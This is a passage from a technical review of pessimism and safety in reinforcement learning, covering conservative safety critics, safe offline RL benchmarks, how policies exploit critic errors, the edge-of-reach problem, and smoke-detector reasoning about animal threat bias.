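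maximise the average discounted sum of rewards, subject to: average discounted sum of costs ≤ *b*

where *b* is the budget for harm. If each crash has a cost of 1 and the task lasts one step, the average cost is the probability of a crash. A budget of 0.1% rules out always taking D, which crashes 1% of the time.

The limit on average harm still lets the agent take D sometimes. A policy that takes D one time in ten, and A otherwise, crashes in exactly 0.1% of cases and averages 5.1, slightly more than A alone. If A and D are the only options, this is the best policy within the limit. An agent under such a limit will therefore cause as much harm as the limit allows whenever doing so earns more reward.

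Many algorithms solve such problems by maximising reward − λ × cost, where λ is the penalty for harm. They raise λ while the cost is over budget and lower it otherwise. A overtakes D only when λ exceeds 100 points per crash. If an engineer guessed a fixed λ of 10, D would still lead by 5.9 to 5. With a budget, the engineer only has to decide how much harm is acceptable, and the algorithm finds λ.

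Mahajan and Seymour suggest that it is reasonable to trade some harms against reward, but better to treat others, such as severe injury, as limits. However, a limit is only useful if the agent can predict the harm, which makes pessimism relevant again.

### A critic that overestimates danger

A safety critic is a learned function that predicts future harm instead of reward. It can make the same kinds of errors as any other critic, but the dangerous ones are underestimates rather than overestimates, because an agent that minimizes predicted harm will tend to choose actions whose harm the critic underestimates.

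Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, deal with this by reversing the sign of the penalty in conservative Q-learning (CQL). Their method is for online learning, where an agent has to act in the world before it has learned to do so well. The environment sends a signal of 1 if a catastrophic failure occurs, which ends the episode, and 0 otherwise. Since an episode can contain at most one failure, the average sum of these signals is the probability of failure. The safety critic Q_C learns to predict this probability by minimising

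½ × average squared Bellman error + α × ( average Q_C of the recorded actions − average Q_C of the policy's actions )

The second term raises the predicted risk of actions the current policy favours and lowers the predicted risk of actions in the data. In the earlier example with two actions, one made up 90% of the data and the policy chose both equally often. With α at 0.05, a single update raises the rare action's predicted risk by 20 percentage points and lowers the common one's by about 2, so the policy's average predicted risk rises by about 9 points.

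Just as CQL could overestimate the value of a common action, this version can underestimate its danger. If the action had a 2% chance of causing a failure, the critic would rate it as almost perfectly safe.

### Rejecting risky actions

The agent consults the safety critic each time it acts. It draws an action from its policy and carries it out only if the predicted risk is at or below a threshold:

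ε = (1 − γ) × ( χ − failure rate in the previous round of training )

Here χ is the highest failure probability the engineer will accept. If γ is 0.99, χ is 3% and the agent failed in 1% of the previous round's episodes, the threshold is 0.01 × 0.02, or 0.02%. If the agent failed in more than 3% of episodes, the threshold is negative, so no probability can meet it.

When an action fails the test, the agent draws another. In practice it stops after 100 attempts and, if none passes, takes the action with the lowest predicted risk. So the test makes risky actions less likely, but it can't prevent them when every candidate looks dangerous.

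The safety critic also affects how the policy learns. Each update raises expected reward minus λ times predicted risk, with λ adjusting as in other constrained problems. A second constraint, δ, limits how much the new policy's action probabilities may differ from the old policy's. The agent needs this limit because its failure data come only from the old policy, and a policy that changed a lot in one update could be much more dangerous.

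### The bound on failures during learning

Bharadhwaj and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every update satisfies

new policy's failure probability ≤ χ + ζ − Δ/(1 − γ) + √(2δ) γ ε_C / (1 − γ)²

The bound starts from the accepted limit χ. The term ζ is the error from estimating the old policy's failure rate from a limited number of episodes, and it shrinks with more data. Δ is the amount by which the safety critic overestimates the extra risk of the policy's actions, so more pessimism gives a lower bound. The last term accounts for the change in policy, and its ε_C is the largest difference in risk that the new policy could make in any state by choosing a single action.

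The last term can be very large. In the experiments, γ was 0.99 and δ was 0.01, which makes the term about 1,400 × ε_C. If the new policy changed the risk by one percentage point in some state, the term would be 14, whereas a probability cannot exceed 1. To cancel it, the critic would have to overestimate the extra risk by 14 percentage points.

Nobody can calculate ε_C before the update, so Bharadhwaj and colleagues substitute its largest possible value, 2. With their experimental settings, Δ would then have to exceed 28. But they also cap the critic's predictions at 1, so Δ can't exceed 2 if those predictions stay above 0. The theorem therefore guarantees the limit in these experiments only if each update changes the risk much less than it could in the worst case.

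The proof also assumes that the critic overestimates risk. Early in training, when a new robot is most likely to damage itself, the critic's errors are large and may go in either direction, and the agent sometimes has to act even though no candidate action has passed the test. Bharadhwaj and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee fails during this period.

Another theorem bounds the total number of failures. If the engineer tightens χ over time in proportion to 1/√*t*, the bound grows with the square root of the number of steps, so training for four times as long would at most double it.

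### Fewer failures in simulation

Bharadhwaj and colleagues tested the method on five simulated tasks. A point and a car each had to reach a goal without staying in traps for too long. A robot arm had to push an upright block across a table without toppling it in one task, and keep a block inside a boundary in another. A four-legged robot had to walk without falling.

They compared the method with ordinary reinforcement learning, the same algorithm plus a penalty of 10 points per failure, and constrained policy optimisation, an established method for constrained problems. They also compared it with a safety critic made from an ensemble of 20 networks, which detected uncertainty from the networks' disagreement.

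The conservative safety critic reduced the failure rate by up to 50% compared with earlier methods for safe exploration, while earning about as much reward or more. Constrained policy optimisation and the ensemble also eventually brought failures close to zero, but took longer. Lowering χ reduced failures but slowed gains in reward. Even with χ at 0, the agents failed quite often at first. Average failures dropped below the chosen limit after about 500 episodes.

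These experiments count failures in the environment as well as reward, so they show whether pessimism makes an agent behave cautiously. They are less informative about how much pessimism the agent needs. Changing α from 0.05 to 5 made almost no difference to performance, so some of the benefit may come simply from having a safety critic and rejecting the actions it rates as risky.

### Learning safety from recorded data

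Offline learning removes the danger of failures during training, but the agent can't test whether an action is as safe as its critic predicts. *Constraints Penalized Q-learning for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Zhan and Zhu, 2021) considers datasets that mix safe behaviour with unsafe behaviour that earns more reward. A policy that must stay close to all of this data will copy some of the unsafe actions. Deleting the unsafe records removes useful information about how to earn reward.

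Their method, constraints-penalised Q-learning (CPQ), doesn't force the policy to match the data. It treats unfamiliar actions as if they were harmful:

1. A generative model learns which actions are typical of the data in each state. When the policy proposes an action that the model flags as unfamiliar, training pushes the cost critic's estimate for it up to about 1.5 times the permitted limit.
2. The reward critic ignores the future value of any next action whose predicted cost exceeds the limit, and puts 0 in the Bellman target in its place.
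3. The actor learns to maximise estimated reward, with every action over the cost limit again counting as 0.

In the warehouse example, turning left had a target of 2 + 0.9 × 10 = 11. If the cost critic's estimate for unloading is over the limit, the target falls to 2, and the robot has much less reason to turn left.

The conservative safety critic reverses the CQL penalty. Xu and colleagues chose not to do this because it would also raise the predicted cost of familiar actions whenever the policy favoured them. CPQ raises the predicted cost only for flagged actions. It also uses the lower of two critics' estimates for reward but not for cost, because the lower cost estimate would understate the harm.

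Replacing a value with 0 is pessimistic only if rewards are never negative, which Xu and colleagues assume. If unloading were worth −50, replacing that value with 0 would make it look better. When every action in a state exceeds the limit, they all score 0, and the actor has no reason to choose the least harmful one.

They tested CPQ on three simulated robots, limiting the total torque applied to the joints because high torque wears out motors. Half of each dataset came from a safe policy and half from an unsafe one with higher reward. CPQ stayed within the limit and earned more reward than two methods that combined offline learning with an adjustable penalty on torque. It sometimes used less torque than the limit allowed because the generative model had wrongly flagged familiar actions as unfamiliar.

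### Results on shared benchmarks

Later researchers mostly use DSRL, a collection of datasets for simulated navigation, movement and driving tasks in which each record includes a reward and a cost. They usually report a policy's reward and cost. Reward is scaled so that 0 matches the worst episode in the dataset and 1 matches the best. Cost is divided by the limit, so a policy counts as safe if its average cost is at most 1.

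*Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (Keswani, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compared eight methods on 26 of these tasks. The table gives average reward followed by average cost for seven of them. BCQ-Lag is one of the combined methods that CPQ outperformed in 2021. CDT is a transformer that predicts actions from a requested reward and cost, and LSPC learns a generative model of safe actions.

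| Method | Safety-Gymnasium (9 tasks) | Bullet-Safety-Gym (8) | MetaDrive (9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 0.49 / 7.67 | 0.72 / 10.58 | 0.40 / 3.21 |
| BCQ-Lag | 0.52 / 12.58 | 0.71 / 10.63 | 0.59 / 7.48 |
| CDT | 0.61 / 3.65 | 0.63 / 2.09 | 0.25 / 1.45 |
| CPQ | 0.05 / 11.51 | 0.32 / 5.28 | −0.06 / 0.24 |
| LSPC | 0.49 / 1.29 | 0.43 / 0.32 | 0.59 / 1.22 |
| FISOR | 0.33 / 0.39 | 0.39 / 0.10 | 0.36 / 0.25 |
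| FOCAL | 0.47 / 0.39 | 0.54 / 0.17 | 0.35 / 0.70 |

CPQ did much worse here than in its original tests. It stayed within the cost limit on only 12 of the 26 tasks, and on all 12 its reward was no better than the worst recorded episode's. On one car task its cost was 40 times the limit. The method was therefore too lax on some tasks and too restrictive to be useful on others. Its original tests covered three robots and one type of cost, too few to reveal this.

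Only FISOR and FOCAL stayed within the limit on every task. Keswani and colleagues introduced FOCAL, which builds on FISOR. Both use a critic that predicts the worst violation still to come, whereas most other methods add up expected costs. A positive prediction means the agent probably can't avoid a violation from its current state.

FOCAL trains two of these hazard critics and uses the higher prediction, while for reward it uses the lower of two estimates. In states where the agent can still avoid a violation, the policy learns to raise reward while staying near the recorded actions. In other states, it learns to reduce the violation, which solves the problem CPQ has when every action is over the limit. To choose an action, the agent generates several candidates, discards those with a positive predicted violation and takes the one with the highest predicted reward. If no candidates remain,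 it takes the one with the lowest predicted violation.

A policy labelled "safe" in these results may still violate the constraint several times in an episode, because Keswani and colleagues set the limit at 10 units of cost per episode for Safety-Gymnasium and 5 for the others. The label also rests on an average over three training runs, which can hide a run that exceeded the limit. On one car task, FOCAL's average cost was 0.65 with a standard deviation of 1.10, which is possible only if at least one of the three runs exceeded the limit.

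Other recent papers report good results on the same datasets, but their numbers are hard to compare. *Q-learning Penalized Transformer for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that its method outperforms strong competitors across 38 tasks. *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also covers 38 tasks but averages results over three cost limits. *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a strict cost limit of 5 for its main results. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) normalises cost by the range between a minimum and a maximum, so a score of 0.5 in that paper doesn't mean half the limit.

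*Beyond Hard Constraints* also points out a problem with the published results of one earlier method. The method's developers tested the policy in the simulator every 20,000 training steps and reported results for the best version. This breaks the rules of offline learning, and in a real application each test could have caused harm.

### Someone has to label the harm

All of these methods need data on when harm occurred. The conservative safety critic needs only a single failure signal, while the DSRL datasets include a harm score for every step. A hospital's records may show which patients died without showing which treatment decisions put them in danger. These methods can't limit a harm that nobody recorded, but *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Misra and colleagues, 2023) shows that an agent can behave safely without harm labels, and even with a wrong reward, if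 pessimism keeps it near harmless data.

Human judgments can replace some of the missing measurements. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) trains a policy on human feedback about recorded behaviour. *Certified Safety Curation* (2026) uses preference data to select safe records for training, and tests this on 15 DSRL tasks. When the method can't certify that a selection is safe enough, it returns a conservative selection and explicitly marks it as uncertified. This is more useful to an engineer than a cost estimate with no indication of whether to trust it.

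### Rare failures leave few records

As an agent gets better at avoiding failure, its safety critic has fewer failures to learn from. If an action causes a failure 0.1% of the time, there is a 67% chance that 400 records of it contain no failures. Justifying 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 records without a failure.

CVaR has the same weakness. 400 records of action D would typically include between two and six losses. As losses rise from two to six, the estimated average would fall from 6.5 to 5.5, but the estimated CVaR at 5% would fall from −3 to −23. A risk-averse agent may therefore also need to be pessimistic about its estimate of risk.

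If the data contain no failures, every Bellman target for the safety critic can settle at 0. Any difference in estimated risk between actions then comes only from the conservative penalty, which depends on how often each action appears in the data. The agent therefore avoids unfamiliar actions, whether or not they are dangerous.

Records of near misses can help the critic learn about danger. In the car task, Bharadhwaj and colleagues also tried giving the agent a signal for every moment it spent in a trap, so the critic could learn before the damage became fatal. The method again had significantly fewer failures than its competitors. Starting with 1,000 records labelled safe or unsafe also reduced failures. Neither remedy works for accidents that come without warning and that nobody has seen before.

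### When everything looks dangerous

If α is too large, the safety critic may rate every action as too risky. Bharadhwaj and colleagues note that the agent would then keep drawing candidates and never act, so they stop after 100. This problem doesn't appear in their theoretical analysis, where more overestimation only strengthens the guarantee on failures and can even improve the bound on reward.

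Milder overestimation can slow learning less noticeably. If the critic wrongly rates a harmless action above the threshold, the agent will usually reject it and so won't collect the data that would correct the mistake. This is a form of pessimistic underexploration caused by the safety critic. The agent may still learn from similar actions, or try the rejected one when every candidate exceeds the threshold.

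Mahajan and Seymour describe a general trade-off between safety and the speed of learning, and cite theoretical work showing that stricter limits slow the learning of rewards in constrained problems. The experiments with different values of χ are consistent with this. Bharadhwaj and colleagues say their method will not work without further assumptions when failure is hard to avoid, as with a robot that can barely balance. Their four-legged robot began training with a controller that already kept it standing.

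## How a policy can still exploit a pessimistic critic

An actor trained with a pessimistic critic still maximises the critic's value estimates. Those estimates are also learned, and for some actions the pessimistic correction is too small to remove the overestimate. Training pushes the policy towards those actions because their estimated values are too high, as it did before the correction was added.

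Gao and colleagues write the adjusted estimate in a form that makes this easy to see:

pessimistic estimate = true value + error − penalty

A critic can rate an action highly because its true value is high or because the critic overestimates it by a lot. A pessimistic critic subtracts a penalty from its estimate, but the rating can still be high if the overestimate is much larger than the penalty. The policy therefore drifts towards actions whose errors the penalty fails to cover.

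### Choosing among a thousand lower bounds

Suppose an agent has 1,000 possible actions and a 95% lower bound on the value of each, so each bound has a 5% chance of being above the true value. On average, 50 bounds will be too high. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 1,000 bounds hold is effectively zero.

The agent takes the action with the highest lower bound, which favours actions whose bounds exceed their true values. Suppose there are 1,000 actions, all worth 0, and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. A 95% lower bound is then the estimate minus 1.645. The highest estimate averages 3.24, so the highest bound averages about 1.6, and the chosen action is almost certainly one of the 50 or so whose bounds are above 0. Because the penalty is the same for every action, pessimism also doesn't change which action the agent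 picks.

If we add a familiar action that is worth 1 and has no error or penalty, a worthless action can beat it only with an estimate above 2.645. At least one of the 1,000 worthless actions has such an estimate in 98% of datasets, so the policy makes the wrong choice in 98% of datasets even though each action's bound is right 95% of the time.

Taking the lower of two critics' estimates has the same weakness. If the critics err independently and each is as likely to be too high as too low, both are too high on a quarter of the actions, or about 250 of the 1,000. An actor that maximises the lower estimate, as in soft actor-critic, tends to choose those actions. The highest of the 1,000 lower estimates averages about 1.97, compared with 3.24 for a single critic. Taking the minimum therefore removes about 40% of the overestimate, and less if the critics' errors are correlated.

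The remedy is to use bounds that hold for all actions at once. The simplest way to get them is to divide the permitted chance of failure among the actions. To be 95% sure that all 1,000 bounds hold, each can have only a 0.005% chance of failing, which raises the penalty from 1.645 to 3.89 standard deviations. A worthless action then beats the familiar one in about 0.05% of datasets. Even a million actions would need a penalty of only 5.33 standard deviations, so the number of actions is not the main obstacle.

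Knowing the standard deviation is the harder requirement. If the engineer thinks it is 1 but it is 2, the penalty of 3.89 is too small, and the agent picks a worthless action in more than 99% of datasets. Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022), in *Why So Pessimistic?*, note that provably correct uncertainty estimates require very simple environments, typically with a finite number of states and actions or with linear rewards and dynamics. A neural critic's errors also depend on how the network generalises and on earlier errors in its targets, and nobody knows their distribution in advance. With continuous actions, there are infinitely many bounds to satisfy, so dividing the chance of failure among them works only if something limits how sharply the errors can vary between neighbouring actions.

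### False peaks

A lower bound can mislead the actor even if it is correct for every action. Suppose an action is a number *a* between −1 and 1, its true value is also *a*, and the data contain only actions near 0. If the penalty is 2|*a*|, the lower bound is *a* − 2|*a*|, which is highest at 0. The policy therefore learns to choose 0, although the best action is 1.

Ciosek and colleagues call such a peak a spurious maximum. Upper bounds are less prone to spurious maxima. If a smooth upper bound closely follows the true values on one side of an action, it can't have a spurious maximum at that action. Soft actor-critic rewards varied actions, which stops the policy from narrowing completely but doesn't direct it away from the spurious maximum.

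In the example, the critic's estimate at 0 is correct, so the policy misses a better action but doesn't exploit an error. Exploitation occurs when the critic overestimates an action's value by more than the penalty subtracts, so that the peak is too high.

There is little direct evidence for false peaks. Ciosek and colleagues plotted the critic's lower bound in six randomly chosen states from training runs on the four-legged Ant robot, and they cite one of the six as an example of a false peak. The plots show the lower bound and the policy along a random direction, but not the true values, so they can't establish that the peak is false.

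The indirect evidence is better. On a humanoid robot, an algorithm that explores with an upper bound averaged 5,033 points, compared with 4,586 for soft actor-critic. When the exploring policy followed the lower bound instead, performance fell on the humanoid but changed little or not at all on the other robots. The algorithm's tuned actor was also more pessimistic than one that takes the minimum of the two critics' ratings. In one setting, it maximised their mean minus 3.65 standard deviations. For ratings of 10 and 6, that gives 0.7, while the minimum is 6. An online agent can therefore keep a very pessimistic actor if it collects data away from the peak of the lower bound.

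Zhang and colleagues' offline method moves each next action in the direction that raises the lower bound. They argue that this leads to actions with less uncertainty, and their proof that training converges relies on that claim. But the lower bound can also rise when uncertainty does. Suppose two critics both rate one action 5, but rate a neighbouring action 7 and 9. Moving to the neighbouring action raises the lower bound from 5 to 7, even though the critics disagree more about it. The improved scores they report suggest that the method can still help, but raising the lower bound doesn't ensure that the new action is more reliable.

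### When critics share a target

An ensemble's disagreement is a useful warning only if its critics can make different mistakes. Many algorithms train all their critics on one shared target, computed from their lowest value estimate or from their average estimate minus a penalty. Ghasemipour and colleagues show that the shared target can turn the penalty into a bonus.

With independent targets, each critic learns from its own estimate of the next action's value. The algorithm computes the lower confidence bound from the finished estimates and uses it only to train the policy. With shared targets, the algorithm also subtracts the penalty when computing each target.

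The trouble comes from generalisation. Training a network on one state-action pair changes its estimates for others, sometimes in the opposite direction. Suppose critics disagree about pair X with a standard deviation of 1 and about pair Y with a standard deviation of 4. Y's value enters the target of some record, and raising that target by 1 happens to lower the estimate for X by 0.5. With a discount factor of 0.9, the total penalty on X under shared targets is

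1 + 0.9 × (−0.5) × 4 = −0.8

The penalty on Y raises X's estimate by 1.8, which outweighs X's own penalty of 1. X's supposed lower bound is therefore 0.8 higher than its estimate would be without pessimism.

With independent targets, each critic's deviations pass through training before the algorithm measures how much the critics disagree. If the deviations for X and Y are independent, the penalty on X is √(1² + 1.8²), or about 2.1. A standard deviation can't be negative, so this order can't produce a bonus.

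The general proof applies to idealised, infinitely wide networks. Ghasemipour and colleagues also ran 1,000 simulations of linear critics on small random datasets. They discarded runs in which the estimates might have diverged. In 221 of the remaining runs, at least one state-action pair received a bonus. Because the data were pure noise, this shows that bonuses arise easily, but not how common they are in real problems.

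The paper's own algorithm, MSG, uses independent targets. In two large mazes with a simulated four-legged robot, it scored 72.6 and 71.4 with 64 critics, while the best earlier method in the comparison scored 39.6 and 47.5. Both versions with shared targets failed completely on the harder mazes, although their code differed from MSG's by only two lines. On walking and running tasks, taking a shared minimum over four critics worked as well as MSG, but with 64 critics it did much worse on 7 of 12 datasets. SAC-N also uses shared targets and did well on similar tasks with hundreds of critics, so shared targets aren't always harmful.

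Even with independent targets, the critics' disagreement isn't an accurate measure of their error. On the large mazes, MSG's best settings with 64 critics subtracted eight standard deviations from the average. If disagreement matched the size of the errors and the errors were normally distributed, that bound would almost never fail, and a much smaller penalty should have been enough. Ghasemipour and colleagues found that on datasets with little variety, such as recordings of an expert, the ensemble could also need a penalty like the one in conservative Q-learning (CQL). Ensembles that required less computation, including one whose critics share most of a single network, were unreliable in the mazes.

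### The edge-of-reach problem

Methods that train on simulated experience can leave the critic untrained in some states it has to evaluate. *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sims, Lu and colleagues, 2024) traces this to the short simulations these methods use to keep model errors from accumulating.

Each simulation starts from a recorded state and runs for a fixed number of steps. Suppose the dataset covers positions 0 to 10 in a corridor, the robot moves at most one position per step, and simulations last five steps. The robot can reach position 15 only on the last step. The estimated value of position 15 therefore enters the Bellman target for position 14, but no simulation continues from 15, so the critic is never trained on what happens there. If its estimate for position 15 is too high, running more simulations won't correct it.

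Sims and colleagues tested whether this matters by replacing the learned model with the environment's true dynamics. Methods such as MOPO and the more recent MOBILE subtract a penalty for uncertainty about the model, and with a perfect model that penalty is zero. If model errors were the only problem, the agents should have improved. The table gives average scores over three datasets for each robot. RAVL is the team's method, which takes the lowest estimate from an ensemble of critics and has no penalty for model uncertainty.

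| Robot | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, true dynamics | RAVL, learned model | RAVL, true dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 84.8 | 76.4 | 85.2 | 87.7 |
| Hopper | 107.7 | 31.6 | 101.3 | 103.3 |
| Walker2d | 97.6 | 7.6 | 94.9 | 97.0 |

Sims and colleagues say that existing methods "completely fail" with the true dynamics. This is true for the walker and for two of the three hopper datasets, but performance on HalfCheetah fell only a little. On one walker dataset, the Q-values of an agent with no penalty grew so large that they would require rewards of around 100 million per step. Rewards in the simulations stayed below 10, so the critic's own errors must have caused most of the growth.

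In a simpler experiment, training drove the policy toward these errors. An agent moved around a plane with known rewards and dynamics, in simulations of 10 steps instead of the full 30. Its performance improved for the first 25 rounds of training. The policy then began to head toward places where the critic had not been trained, and after about 160 rounds it reached edge-of-reach states and performance collapsed. The final policy headed for an arbitrary state at the edge, regardless of the rewards. When the team supplied the correct values for edge-of-reach states, which made up only 0.4% of the states in training, the agent learned successfully.

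On this account, penalties for model uncertainty work because they accidentally lower the critic's untrained values. They are meant for model errors, but uncertainty tends to be higher far from the data, where edge-of-reach states also tend to be. As the model improves, the penalty shrinks but the critic's errors remain. RAVL's results show that pessimism can fix the problem when it applies to the critic's uncertainty. The long simulations that Ni and colleagues use are another remedy.

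### When following the critic more closely helps

Park, Frans and colleagues (2024), in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, found that a policy that follows the critic more closely often does better, which suggests that exploiting critic errors is not always the main problem. They trained critics first and then used several methods to extract a policy from each. One of these, advantage-weighted regression, imitates the recorded actions and gives more weight to those the critic rates highly. The method that usually worked best adjusts the policy directly to increase the critic's estimates, with an imitation term to keep its actions close to those in the data.

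Training the policy to maximize the critic's value estimates matched or beat weighted imitation in 15 of 16 combinations of task and critic. On varied data from a simulated walker, it scored 191, compared with 99 for weighted imitation using the same type of critic. Weighted imitation can only blend the recorded actions, while maximizing the critic's estimates can find somewhat better actions beyond them.

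This is good evidence that following the critic too cautiously can waste what it has learned. But these critics never evaluated the new policy's actions during training, so an overrated action couldn't inflate the targets of earlier states. The imitation term also limited how far the policy could move from the actions in the data, and Park and colleagues tuned its strength for each setting. The results don't show that a policy could safely maximise the critic without such a limit.

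They also found that policies often lose performance in unfamiliar states. They let trained agents continue learning online in six tasks and compared the agents' actions with an expert's. In many tasks, the agents' actions moved closer to the expert's in the states they visited but not in the recorded states, and the change in visited states tracked the improvement in returns. A policy may act poorly in an unfamiliar state because it never trained there, rather than because it is exploiting a critic error. Lowering the values of unusual actions in recorded states doesn't teach it what to do elsewhere.

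### Searching the critic while acting

In most of the methods so far, the policy exploits the critic during training and then runs without it. Some agents also consult the critic each time they act. Park and colleagues tested a technique that takes the policy's proposed action *a* and shifts it before the agent carries it out:

*a* ← *a* + β × (slope of Q at *a*)

The number β sets the size of the shift. A related technique keeps training the policy on the states it meets after deployment. Both techniques raised returns on many of the eight test tasks without updating the critic. Small steps toward higher value estimates from a frozen critic can evidently lead to real improvements, even in states where the policy is unreliable.

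A policy that learned from a faulty critic keeps the resulting behavior until someone retrains it, even if the critic improves. An agent that searches while acting benefits from a better critic immediately, but it can also find new errors in every state it enters, including states far from the critic's training data. A larger search makes this more likely, because the highest of many noisy estimates tends to be more inflated than the highest of a few.

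Safety critics are vulnerable to the same kind of selection. In the method from Bharadhwaj and colleagues, the agent keeps drawing actions until one passes the safety test. Suppose 99% of the policy's proposals in some state are dangerous, and the safety critic passes every safe action but also 1% of the dangerous ones. About half of the actions that pass will then be dangerous, even though the critic classifies 99% of all proposals correctly.

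### Errors in the value, the uncertainty and the reward

A larger penalty helps with some problems but not others. In the earlier example, the four lucky records of action B made its estimated value too high, and either a penalty or more records can correct that error.

An error in the uncertainty estimate is harder to fix. Suppose ten critics are trained on data with no records of action C, and all estimate its value at between 8 and 9 when the true value is −100. A penalty based on their disagreement is far too small because the critics are wrong in the same way. Multiplying the penalty by ten barely helps, and adding critics that generalise similarly may not help. A penalty based on the number of records would work better.

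The reward itself may also be wrong. Suppose a warehouse robot earns 6 points for scanning a parcel twice and 5 for delivering one. The designers wanted deliveries, but the higher Q-value for scanning twice is correct, because Q-values predict reward. The penalty for each action is 6/√*n*, where *n* is the number of records of that action, so with 400 records of deliveries, the penalty for delivering is 0.3.

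| Records of scanning twice | Lower bound for scanning twice | Lower bound for delivering | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.0 | 4.7 | Deliver |
| 25 | 4.8 | 4.7 | Scan twice |
| 400 | 5.7 | 4.7 | Scan twice |

Pessimism suppresses the unwanted behaviour, scanning twice, only while it is rare in the data. As records of it accumulate, the penalty shrinks and the robot becomes more likely to scan twice. A penalty for scarce data can't correct the reward once those data are plentiful. Li and colleagues showed that a policy that stays near harmless data can still behave well under a wrong reward, but the protection then comes from the recorded behaviour.

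### Measuring how much exploitation remains

Despite these objections, pessimism can still be useful even if it doesn't remove exploitation. Taking the lower of two estimates removed part of the overestimate in the 1,000-action example, RAVL's pessimism prevented the collapse on the walker, and CQL avoided the enormous overestimates that other methods produced on the hopper.

However, low estimates on average don't prove that a policy has stopped exploiting errors. If a critic underestimates the best action by 100 and a worse one by 90, the worse action gains 10 points in the comparison. The critic's predictions will be too low, and the agent may still make the wrong choice. What matters is the difference between the errors:

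value lost by the choice ≤ error for the chosen action − error for the best action

Here each error is the pessimistic estimate minus the true value. The inequality holds whenever the agent picks the action with the highest estimate.

With a simulator, researchers could measure how much value an agent loses through its choices, and whether it loses more by overrating bad actions or by underrating good ones. They could train several agents on the same data with different penalties, including no penalty, and then reset the simulator to a sample of states. In each state they would try many actions, let the agent's policy continue from there, and average the returns to estimate each action's true value.

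Researchers could then let each agent use its frozen critic to pick the best of 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 candidate actions. The highest estimate will tend to rise with the number of candidates, but the true value of the chosen action may eventually level off or drop. If pessimism reduces exploitation, this should happen at a larger number of candidates with a suitable penalty than without one, and any drop should be smaller. Counting falls and collisions in the same runs would show whether the agent also becomes more cautious.

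## Why animals overreact to possible threats

Engineers lower value estimates mainly because a policy favors actions whose values are overestimated. Animals also treat uncertain things as worse than they probably are, but biologists usually explain this by the fact that some mistakes do more harm than others. A bird that flees from a harmless shadow loses a few seconds of feeding, while one that ignores a hawk may die.

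Threat bias is an animal's tendency to treat ambiguous or novel things as dangerous more often than the odds alone warrant. It can take several forms. Suppose a rustle in the grass comes from a predator 2% of the time. An animal with a low threshold for responding estimates this chance correctly and flees anyway. An animal with a biased belief might put the chance at 20%. An animal that learns faster from bad outcomes than from good ones raises its estimate a lot after an attack and lowers it only a little after a harmless rustle. All three may flee from the same rustle, so their flight alone doesn't show which bias they have.

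### The smoke-detector principle

People put up with false alarms from smoke detectors because a detector that missed a fire would be far worse. Nesse (2018), in *The smoke detector principle*, applies this reasoning to anxiety, pain, vomiting and other defences. If fleeing gives complete protection, an animal should flee whenever

probability of danger > cost of fleeing / cost of an attack

If an animal loses 1 unit by fleeing and 200 by failing to flee from a predator, it does better on average to flee whenever the chance of a predator is above 0.5%. At a 2% chance, it loses an average of 0.02 × 200 = 4 units by staying, four times as much as by fleeing.

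In Nesse's example, fleeing uses 100 calories and prevents a lion attack that would do harm equivalent to losing 10,000. The animal should therefore flee when a noise has at least a 1% chance of coming from a lion, and Nesse concludes that 99% of flights will be false alarms. That figure holds only for noises exactly at the 1% threshold. Many of the noises that make an animal run are more likely than that to come from a lion, so the overall share of false alarms is lower.

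| Number of noises | Chance of a predator | Average number of predators | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 0.1% | 0.9 | Stay |
| 80 | 2% | 1.6 | Flee |
| 20 | 60% | 12 | Flee |

The animal knows the true odds that a predator is present. It flees 100 times, and about 86 of those flights are false alarms. Its losses are 100 from fleeing and, on average, 180 from predators it ignores, for a total of 280. An animal that also knew the true odds but fled only when a predator was more likely than not would have far fewer false alarms, but it would lose 520 in total.

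Nesse made similar calculations in an earlier paper, *Natural selection and the regulation of defenses* (2005). He assumed that the intensities of dangerous and harmless cues follow overlapping bell curves with averages two standard deviations apart. If the two kinds of cue are equally common and a missed danger does 10 times as much harm as a response, 37% of responses are false alarms. If a missed danger does 1,000 times as much harm, the share is 50%. If, in addition, only a tenth of cues are dangerous, it is 89%.

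Sharper senses make false alarms less common. With the averages four standard deviations apart, false alarms make up 65% of responses instead of 89%, which Nesse calls a small improvement. On his assumptions, the share of harmless cues that set off the alarm also falls from 91% to about 21%, although he says it stays the same. He found no measurements of these curves for any real defence system, so the principle explains why frequent false alarms can be the best policy but can't be used to judge whether a particular animal has too many.

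When a defence can vary in strength, imprecise control is another reason to overreact. In one of Nesse's models, the loss caused by the defence itself rises steadily with its strength, while the loss caused by the threat falls steeply at first and then levels off. Responding three units too weakly adds about five times as much to the total loss as responding three units too strongly. An animal that can't control its response exactly should therefore aim a little high. It should aim a little low when the defence is dangerous in excess, as with a fever high enough to cause seizures.

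The smoke-detector threshold depends on how bad an attack would be, which conservative Q-learning's penalty doesn't include. Unlike a penalty for scarce data, the threshold doesn't depend on the number of records. An animal that has heard a million rustles and knows that exactly 2% come from predators should still run from every one. This kind of caution doesn't require pessimistic values, because an ordinary critic with accurate estimates would also learn to flee if the reward included the harm of being caught.

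### Error management and biased beliefs

Error management theory, which Martie Haselton and David Buss introduced in 2000, extends the argument to errors in human judgement. Haselton and Nettle (2006), in *The Paranoid Optimist*, illustrate it with a shape on the ground that could be a snake or a stick. Sticks are nine times as common as snakes, and stepping away needlessly costs 1. They measure the evidence by its likelihood ratio, which is how probable the sight would be if the shape were a snake, divided by how probable it would be if it were a stick. The best threshold is

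likelihood ratio = 9 × cost of a false alarm / cost of a missed snake

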